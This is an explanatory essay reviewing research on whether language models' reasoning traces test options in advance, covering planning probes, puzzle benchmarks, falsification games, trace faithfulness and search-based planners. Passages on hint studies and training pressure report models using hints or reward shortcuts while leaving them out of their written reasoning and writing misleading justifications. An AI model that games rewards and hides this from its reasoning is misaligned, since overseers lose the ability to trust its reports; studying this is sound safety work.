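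The other probes also found little long-range planning, and Xu and colleagues call the planning horizon "myopic". For each of the next two tokens, the probe's five best guesses included the correct one more than half the time. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except on tasks with very regular traces. The probe could predict the length of a parity trace from the start, but that length mostly depends on how many digits the string has. It predicted length poorly in Cycle, where length depends on the unknown distance between two points.

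They also used the early impressions to shorten reasoning. After five tokens of a trace, a program checked the probe's confidence and, if it was very high, had the model skip the rest and answer. Qwen3-32B skipped the rest of its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on none of the parity problems. Its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

For tasks like parity and Cycle, the models seem to work out the result as they write the trace rather than beforehand. The probe may have missed something, and Xu and colleagues didn't change any hidden states. But the models also fail to answer these questions without writing out steps, which suggests the same conclusion. If the models don't have the answer at the start, the written steps can't just report it.

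A model's inability to look far ahead internally doesn't count against foresight in its written reasoning, because trying out options is only necessary when their outcomes aren't already known. The parity task supports the claim that a model can predict by writing, but it doesn't show a choice between alternatives, because the model follows a single chain of steps. Evidence that models reject candidates has to come from tasks in which some attempts fail.

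### Checks that lead nowhere

Backtracking is very common in reasoning traces. Kargupta and colleagues collected 171,485 traces from 17 models, mostly text models, and used GPT-4.1 to mark passages that showed any of 28 elements of reasoning. Every model backtracked in more than 80% of its traces. For comparison, they also collected 54 recordings of 18 people thinking aloud as they solved some of the same problems.

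A passage can be marked as backtracking even if the model learned nothing from the failed attempt. The human annotators noticed that models often rechecked claims and returned to paths they had already explored. Models also frequently looked for contradictions but missed them or failed to respond properly. In terms of the four conditions, such a model has candidates and tries to evaluate them, but the evaluation doesn't control what it does next.

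One of the problems was the classic puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They can't, because every domino covers one black and one white square and the two missing corners have the same colour. One participant saw this almost at once and explained it in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632. The model began with the false idea that the colours alternate along a diagonal, came close to the right idea, and then went on checking squares and proposing other explanations.

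The models didn't always write more than people. On a question about reforming health care, a participant used 2,071 tokens to choose criteria, look up different systems and rank them, while DeepSeek-R1 used 747.

The closest comparison between people and models used only 30 hand-annotated traces. People assessed their own knowledge or abilities in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for models, and used abstraction in 54%, compared with 36% for models. Models worked backwards from the goal more often than people. Some of the differences may come from the method, because people don't say everything they think, and the participants could search the web.

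Kargupta and colleagues then gave models instructions based on the order of steps in successful traces. The larger and more capable models mostly improved, with Qwen3-14B gaining 60% on dilemmas relative to its earlier score. The smallest model got much worse on average, and all the models failed completely on design problems. Each model had previously got half of its test problems wrong, and it might have solved some of those on a second try without the instructions. Still, the size of some gains suggests that models can reason better than they do by default.

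### Puzzles with many moves

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted problems whose difficulty they could control and whose every step a program could check. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

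"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of different sizes. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero.

The most relevant result for foresight is the order of attempts in the traces. Shojaee and colleagues extracted each solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and checked it with a simulator. On puzzles of medium difficulty, wrong solutions tended to come before right ones, as expected if a system tests candidates and drops the failures. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it found no right solution and often stuck to an early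 wrong one.

As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it could make a mistake before the 50th move. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models lack general problem-solving skills for planning.

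The paper attracted a lot of press coverage and several replies. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi is long but not hard, because a simple method finds the right move at each step. Models asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks succeeded in nearly all cases, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves within the 64,000-token limit set by Shojaee and colleagues would have left fewer than two tokens per move.

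The token limit is a good explanation for failure with 15 disks but a poor one for failure with 8, because solving 8 disks takes only 255 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from 4 disks on. They mostly made legal moves but kept going back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

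Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is also a different task from listing the moves. The recursive solution is in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce it without tracking any disks. The models could produce a correct method, but their failures in the move-by-move version show that they couldn't reliably keep track of the state over hundreds of steps, which is a weakness in prediction. The puzzle hardly tests whether a model can reject bad candidates, since someone who knows the method never has to consider any.

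River Crossing tests this better. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs. As Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out, this version has no solution with six or more pairs, so some of the reported failures were on impossible puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 moves.

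When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs in the two-seat boat. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes about 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

The number of bad options a player has to reject may explain this. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this solves the puzzle for any number of pairs. With five pairs and three seats, most plausible moves lead to a forbidden grouping or a dead end. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore weakest on the puzzles that depended most on testing and rejecting candidates, though it still solved some of them and used the most tokens on them.

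The models in this dispute all date from 2025 or earlier, and there is no reason to expect newer ones to fail at the same sizes. A new test would be more informative about foresight if it varied the number of dead ends separately from the number of moves.

### Looking for cases that would prove a guess wrong

Popper is best known for arguing that scientists should try to refute their theories. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people do this. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set followed the rule. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12. Wason would answer yes, but that set fits both their guess and the real rule, which was any three increasing numbers. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was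 too narrow.

Only six participants got the rule right on their first announcement. According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), those six proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their own guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to language models, with up to 45 tests each. Their cleanest comparison uses the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and on.

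| Model | Rules found, off | Rules found, on | Contradicting tests per fitting test, off | Contradicting tests per fitting test, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With a reasoning trace, the models found more rules but were less inclined to look for contradicting cases. They may have used the trace to check their ideas against the answers they already had, which would have let them reject more wrong rules without running better tests. Models that ran more tests for contradicting cases generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 73% of the rules, with a ratio of 0.66.

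*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and have to work out that the hidden category is "animal". If it guesses "vertebrate" and proposes three vertebrates, the answer will always be yes. It can discover its mistake only by proposing non-vertebrates, such as three insects.

In this game, the more successful reasoning models did look for contradicting cases. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games and expected only 27% of its tests to fit its guess. For most of the ordinary models, that share was between 66% and 82%, and the best of them solved 41% of the games. Two small reasoning models solved only 12% and 21%, fewer than any ordinary model. When GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had nearly always considered a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter.

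The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning models are better at looking for contradicting cases. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways besides reasoning, while Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Together, the results suggest that writing a reasoning trace doesn't make a model look for contradicting cases, but that some models have learned to do so in other ways.

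Testing an example that fits the guess can be useful. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that if a guess is too broad, only examples that fit it can refute it. In both studies the guesses were usually too narrow, which is why testing examples that didn't fit them was so useful.

These games also differ from the server example because the answer to each test comes from outside the model. Proposing three numbers is a harmless action, and the model learns from the reply. The model uses foresight when it chooses the test. For example, it might propose 1, 2, 3 because it has worked out that these numbers fit the rule "increasing" but not "going up by two", so either reply will rule out one of them.

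Simple advice can improve how models choose their tests. Jhaveri and colleagues asked models either to make their next test the opposite of the last one in some respect, or to look for two complementary rules at once. For the models that wrote traces, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced with the first kind of advice. The model also got better at correcting its own maths without further advice. Given five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before the training. For Qwen3-32B the gain was too small to be reliable. Both models still had to be told that their first answer was wrong.

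## Whether the written steps do the work they describe

A trace that lists two plans, finds a fault in one and recommends the other may be a real test of both. It may also be text in the style of a test, written alongside an answer that the model reached in some other way. Researchers who argue about this are often arguing about different claims:

1. **Influence.** The trace affects the answer.
2. **Validity.** Its steps are correct and lead to the answer.
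3. **Completeness.** It reports everything that mattered to the answer.
4. **Correspondence.** Its steps match a simulation that the network runs in its hidden states.

The usual term is faithfulness, meaning the degree to which a trace reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. The term mixes influence with completeness, and some writers also use it for correspondence.

### One question, four traces

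In this invented example, a user asks whether a 40 GB backup and a 20 GB update will both fit on a disk with 50 GB free. A note elsewhere in the prompt reads "The answer is no", which is correct. In each row, only one of the four claims is true.

| Trace and answer | Facts about the model | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| "50 − 40 = 20. The update needs 20. Yes." | If a researcher changes the first result to 5, the answer becomes no. The subtraction is wrong. The note made the model less confident, which the trace omits. The network compares the written numbers without representing a disk. | Influence |
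| "50 − 40 = 10. The update needs 20. No." | The model took its answer from the note and would give it after any trace. It copied the sums from a worked example in the prompt. | Validity |
| "The note says no, so no." | The model did take its answer from the note, and would have done so without writing anything. The note proves nothing about the disk, and the network works out nothing about it. | Completeness |
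| "After the backup, 20 GB are left. No." | The hidden states represent a disk with 20 GB left, as the trace says. But the figure is wrong, and the answer came from the note. | Correspondence |

An experiment that refutes one of these claims may therefore leave the other three untouched.

### The case against reading traces as thinking

The best-known sceptics are Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and their colleagues at Arizona State University. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask other researchers to stop describing a model's written steps as reasoning or thinking. They call the steps "intermediate tokens". They accept that producing these tokens improves answers, and they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model. But they deny that a reader can treat the text as an account of how the model reached its answer, or as a reason to trust that answer.

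Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing in training pushes the steps to be valid, because the reward usually depends only on the final answer. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek later trained R1 on readable English ones. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, accuracy fell, and nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the steps.

They also object to what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem. A person says this when something has just changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs from the last only by having one more token in the input. The same is true of every token a model writes, though, including correct intermediate results. The forward pass that produced "aha" might still have detected an error, since hidden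 states can hold results that the model never writes.

As an alternative, they suggest viewing the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, training would find some text *A* such that

p(correct answer | *T* + *A*) > p(correct answer | *T*)

One speculative proposal distinguishes text that leads to the answer logically from text that merely changes the probabilities of the next tokens. The second kind would not have to make sense to a reader. However, a valid argument too can affect a language model only by changing those probabilities, so telling the two kinds apart requires evidence about the steps themselves.

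Some of that evidence comes from planning problems with wooden blocks. Pan and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, in which written steps helped only when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problem. The gains soon disappeared as the problems became more complex than the examples. If the models had learned a general procedure from the examples, it should have worked on longer problems too.

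The group also worries that traces can mislead users. In one of its experiments, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw a trace or a summary of the trace.

### Mazes with the wrong traces

Nobody can mechanically check whether pages of ordinary English form a valid argument. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models on mazes, with traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid, and the model had to write a path from start to goal.

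A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each one a score:

*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* is the number of rows and columns between the cell and the goal. A cell six steps from the start, with the goal three columns and two rows away, scores 6 + 5 = 11. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next, and its trace records each cell that it adds to the list or finishes with. This is a form of generate and test, because the algorithm proposes steps, estimates how promising they are and leaves the poor ones unexplored before anyone moves through the maze. A model that really carried out A\* in writing would meet the four conditions for foresight.

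Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes. Some networks trained on mazes made of corridors and others on more open, cave-like mazes. Some learned to write the correct A\* trace before the path. Others trained on swapped traces, where each maze came with a different maze's trace but its own correct path. A program replayed each trace the networks wrote and rejected it if, for example, it entered a wall, or if it led to a different path from the network's answer. The table shows their results on 1,000 new mazes of the type they had trained on.

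| Trace in training | Corridors: solved | Corridors: correct paths with a valid trace | Caves: solved | Caves: correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | | | |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Correct, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

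The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did better than those trained on correct ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy everywhere, but in the cave-like mazes it roughly halved the share of correct paths with a valid trace. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They conclude that the traces have to follow a consistent pattern, and that their correctness matters much less.

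Trace length was an equally poor guide to the difficulty of a maze. The rank correlation between the length of the network's traces and the number of steps A\* needed was 0.98 for corridor mazes like those in training, but 0.02 for cave-like mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a network trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid, which has no walls to search around. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) compares trace length to human response times, which psychologists use as an indirect measure of mental effort. A longer response time doesn't by itself identify the process behind it.

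These results are strong evidence that a correct answer doesn't show the trace was valid, but weaker evidence about whether the trace influenced the answer. Training on only useless traces doesn't reward a network for using them, so that network's success doesn't show whether the network trained on correct traces was using its own. To find out, a researcher would have to change a correct trace halfway through and see whether the path changed. The normal networks may even have done worse in the caves because they relied on traces that contained mistakes.

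The check is also strict. One wrong entry invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens, so 97.7% is a very good result for the corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a network on corridor mazes with traces of up to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It solved 16.2% of these, and only about half of its correct paths had a valid trace.

The swapped traces must have helped in some way, because the network with no traces solved only 10% of the corridor mazes. The extra tokens may have given the network more forward passes in which to work on the path in its hidden states. In that case, it might still have compared possible paths internally, but its written steps would tell a reader nothing about them and would contain no foresight.

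### Right answers from wrong derivations

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, September 2026) applied the same approach to school mathematics. It used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems that other researchers had used to argue that language models learn to reason and plan. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step should use, so another program can check a trace against that record.

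In one problem, the model has to work out the total number of organs in a salt marsh of manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees is 3 more than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic is modulo 23, so counting returns to 0 after 22. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

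A trace that added the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees instead of the 21 salivary glands would also reach 16 and then 14. The arithmetic and the answer would both be right, so a reader who checked only the sums would miss that the trace had added organs to animals.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a network with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) with 23. About half of those 750 traces followed the required format and contained no arithmetic errors, but nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, as in the manatee example.

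They also trained networks on damaged traces. In some, they scrambled the words and numbers in the first part of the trace and left the rest intact. A network that always outputs 0 would get about 15% right.

| Trace in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
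| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The networks in the second to fourth rows never wrote a valid trace. The network given traces from other problems scored 81.7%, but the network with no traces did better, so the swapped traces didn't help here. They helped a great deal in the mazes, and it isn't clear why the two tasks differ.

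On problems with 15 or more operations, a trace about the right problem made a very large difference. This is good evidence that the content of the steps was useful, even though some of them were wrong. The scrambled traces also fit this interpretation. When only the first 10% of the sentences in a trace are scrambled, most of the trace remains readable, but the checking program rejects all of it. A trace can therefore score 0% validity whether it is about the wrong problem or contains most of a correct derivation.

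Puduppully and colleagues write that valid traces clearly help with harder problems, but that they did not measure whether a trace is a true record of the computation behind an answer. They also warn against applying numbers from such small networks directly to the most capable models.

The earlier researchers had noticed that networks trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities a question requires, and took this as a sign that the networks plan which ones to calculate. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contained unnecessary steps. When they trained a network on traces that calculated every quantity, only 40% of the traces it wrote for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original network.

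They then kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity in it, for example the salivary glands instead of all the organs. In training, every question had been about the last quantity in the chain of calculations. With the new questions, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on standard problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps belonged to the calculation for the original question, so part of what looked like selecting the necessary steps was a habit of working towards the end of the chain. More than 90% of the correct answers still had no unnecessary steps. That is considerable selection for questions unlike any in training, though it doesn't show that the network selected the steps in advance.

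### Steps that make no difference

The studies of mazes and school mathematics mostly concern validity. To measure influence, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed individual steps in the traces of large reasoning models. They altered the numbers in a step slightly, added the words "The final result is" straight after it, and recorded how likely the model was to give its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

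*N* = p(answer | intact earlier steps, intact step) − p(answer | intact earlier steps, altered step)

*S* = p(answer | altered earlier steps, intact step) − p(answer | altered earlier steps, altered step)

score = (|*N*| + |*S*|) / 2

The first difference, *N*, shows whether the answer depends on the step when all the other steps are intact. But the same result might appear in two places, so that altering one of them has no effect. The second difference, *S*, addresses this by measuring the step's effect when the earlier steps are unreliable. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.6 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.3 to 0.2 when they are not. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

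Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has almost no effect, which in their main comparison means a score of 0.005 or less. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier results. In a smaller model working on competition problems, only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3. Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same trace, although later steps tended to matter more.

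The scores picked out steps the models could do without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. When they removed the highest-scoring steps first, accuracy fell quickly. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on traces with low-scoring steps removed. It still solved 88% of the maths problems, and its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488.

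This seriously undermines the assumption that every step in a trace matters, but the method may miss some real tests. In the earlier server example, a model rejects a plan because an update needs 20 GB and only 10 GB would be left. Changing 10 to 12 would still leave too little space, so the answer would stay the same and the step would get a low score. Changing it to 30 would show that the step matters. Zhao and colleagues also made the model answer immediately, so the score can miss a step whose main effect is to change the model's later reasoning.

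A check that finds no error is similarly hard to interpret, since the answer would have been the same without it. Testing whether a model uses its checks therefore requires giving it an error to find. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which they altered the numbers in a model's earlier steps but left its correct check in place. The model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. In another case, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer.

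Whether a model uses a step seems to depend partly on something in its hidden states that researchers can change. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for decorative steps from the average for influential ones. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states at a step the model had been ignoring could make the model use that step, and even correct an earlier error. Subtracting the vector could make the model ignore a step.

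There is also some evidence on what an altered step does inside the network. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) studied how a small model, Qwen 3-4B, decides whether a request for a music playlist is harmful. They found a direction in its hidden states that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. They then inserted a flawed step in the middle of each trace and tracked the hidden states along this direction. When the flawed step hurt the model's performance, the hidden states shifted and stayed shifted over several later steps. Otherwise, the shift was small and soon faded.

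So when this model relied on its trace, the hidden states and the text changed together. This is relevant to correspondence, but a shift towards "unsafe" is far simpler than a simulation of the consequences of granting the request.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

The best-known tests of completeness add something to the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen answer A. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given a hint, the researchers could tell it had used the hint.

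In such cases, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of its traces and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its trace and so report more of what affected its answers. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a justification for the wrong answer instead.

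Other tests have produced very different figures, so there is no single rate at which reasoning models leave out what influenced them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models with public parameters differed by up to about 50 percentage points in how often they acknowledged hints. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo did so 81.0% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter version 56.9%. The models acknowledged nearly 80% of hints that involved breaking rules and about 70% of hints hidden in the question's metadata.

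A reasoning trace can also influence a model's output without the model acknowledging it. According to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), models can act on misaligned reasoning in a trace and then give an explanation that seems well aligned but omits the trace's influence.

If an omitted hint settled the answer and the model then wrote a comparison of the options to match, the comparison did not control the choice. But the hint may only have suggested an option that the model then tested properly, as when a person tries a friend's idea without saying whose idea it was. In Anthropic's experiment with rewards for wrong answers, the hints clearly took the place of a proper test. In the other experiments, we can't tell from the rate of omission alone which of the two happened. Anthropic also notes that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without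 written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might have to mention what it was doing.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete when the scoring process can see that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, the model sometimes took shortcuts to get a high score. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

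Google sees this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less. The model still took them. After such training, a plan may have guided the model without appearing in the trace, and researchers would have to look for it in the hidden states or the model's behaviour.

### Content and length

If traces helped only by giving the network more forward passes, their content would hardly matter. Three studies gave this idea some support. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that meaningless filler tokens could help a model with certain algorithmic tasks, but only after special training. In the same year, Goyal and colleagues got better results from models trained with pause tokens from the beginning. Jin and colleagues found that longer worked examples in a prompt improved answers, sometimes even when the reasoning in the examples was wrong.

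In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (June 2026), Wang and Reid separated content from length more carefully. They had 25 models answer the same maths questions many times, then paired each short answer they used with one from the same model that followed the same plan but was at least one and a half times as long. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

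Pairing traces by plan matters because models tend to write more when they are struggling. Longer traces went with lower accuracy in unpaired comparisons, but the difference nearly vanished when the plan was held constant. For 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer version was 0.5 percentage points less accurate. Five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output gained 1.9 points from the longer version. Some models without reasoning training also gained on easier problems, in one case by 7.9 points.

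Wang and Reid also examined the extra text. Checks, such as putting a result back into the original equation, were more common when the longer version won than when it lost, but restatement and elaboration were not. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not add or remove the checks themselves. Still, checks are the part of a trace that most resembles the evaluation step in foresight.

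In a second experiment, they rewrote traces in short and long forms with the same calculations, replaced numbers with a placeholder, and had four models finish the answer. The models usually did better with the longer versions, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points. When every number was replaced, this advantage roughly tripled on arithmetic problems. Filler of the same length didn't help, so the models benefited from the wording and not only from the number of tokens.

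The maze results are compatible with Wang and Reid's. A network trained on thousands of meaningless but consistent traces can learn to do useful computation while writing them. Adding filler doesn't help an ordinary reasoning model, which was trained on meaningful traces.

Tasks that a model can't do without writing are further evidence that written steps influence its answers. Qwen3-32B did no better than guessing on parity when it had to answer at once. On problems with 15 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' network scored 98.8% when its training included traces and 24.7% when it didn't. The studies of hints and decorative steps mostly used problems that a model can at least partly solve in its hidden states, which makes the written steps less necessary.

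### What a written test needs

A written trace meets the control condition for Popperian foresight only if the answer depends on what the trace concludes about the candidates. Better answers alone do not show this dependence. The swapped maze traces seem to have improved the answers, but they did not mention the maze in question, so they could not have contained a test of any path through it.

Foresight also needs some validity, though much less than the checking programs require. Predictions have to be right often enough to be worth acting on, but a mistake in a side calculation may not matter, and a creature that misjudges a danger has still looked ahead. For a language model, the important steps are those in which it predicts the result of each option. The invalid traces in the harder school problems are a concern because errors became more common as the problems moved beyond the training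 examples, which is where testing options in advance would be most useful.

If the model simulates by writing, the text doesn't need to correspond to a second simulation in the hidden states. In the server example, the text records the free space after each job, and each forward pass only has to work out the next piece of text from what is already there. If the model did simulate the disk in its hidden states and used that simulation to choose, it would have foresight even if the written steps had no effect on the choice.

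The trace doesn't have to be complete either. Suppose the user in the server example had mentioned being impatient for the update, and this led the model to try the plan with the early update first. The trace doesn't mention the remark, so it is incomplete. But the remark only explains why the model tried that plan first. The model still dropped the plan because it predicted that the disk would run out of space.

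Suppose instead that a note in the prompt gave the right order, and the model followed the note while writing the same trace. A reader could not tell the two cases apart. Changing 10 GB to 30 GB in the trace would distinguish them, because only the first model should then accept the early update.

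## Simulating consequences before acting in an environment

An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and reports the results. In the server example, an agent would run the backup and the update itself, so if its prediction were wrong, it would fill a real disk. The agent could test its plan in its hidden states, in its trace, or with a separate program. Researchers had some early success with the last approach.

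### Search programs built around a model

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, turned the language model LLaMA-33B into a planner by building a search program around it. They called the method Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. Their main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player picks up and stacks blocks to reach a given arrangement. RAP builds a tree of hypothetical moves by repeating four steps:

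1. Starting from the present arrangement, the program follows promising moves until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It adds the possible next moves, and the language model predicts how each one would change the arrangement.
3. The program keeps choosing moves from there, with the model predicting each result, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. It uses the scores from this line of play to update its estimates for the moves that led there.

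A move's score in Blocksworld depends on how probable the model finds the move and on how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement meets. In the first step, the program follows the move given by

move = argmaxₐ [ Q(*s*, *a*) + *w* √( ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *a*) ) ]

Q is the current estimate of the future score. N(*s*) counts the search's visits to the arrangement, N(*s*, *a*) counts how often it has tried the move there, and *w* sets how strongly it favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has visited an arrangement 10 times. A move with an estimate of 0.6 after eight tries gets 1.14, while a move with an estimate of 0.4 after two tries gets 1.47. The program therefore tries the second move again despite its poor results so far.

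In one example, immediately putting the orange block on the red one met one part of the goal but blocked another. LLaMA-33B made this mistake when it wrote a plan directly. RAP also made it in its first rounds, but then explored other moves and found a plan that worked.

| Method | 2-move problems | 4-move problems | 6-move problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
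| LLaMA-33B, at least one of 10 plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Ten separate plans hardly ever included a correct one, so RAP didn't succeed just by making more attempts. But each round uses the model many times, and in Blocksworld the program also lists the legal moves and checks predictions against the goal. On school maths problems, where the program could do neither, RAP's advantage was much smaller. It solved 48.6% with 10 rounds, against 46.8% for a majority vote among 10 ordinary attempts.

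In the same month, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) presented a similar method in *Tree of Thoughts*, but without a separate step for predicting the next state. The language model proposes several ways to continue a partial solution and rates how promising each one is. A simple search program decides which to pursue.

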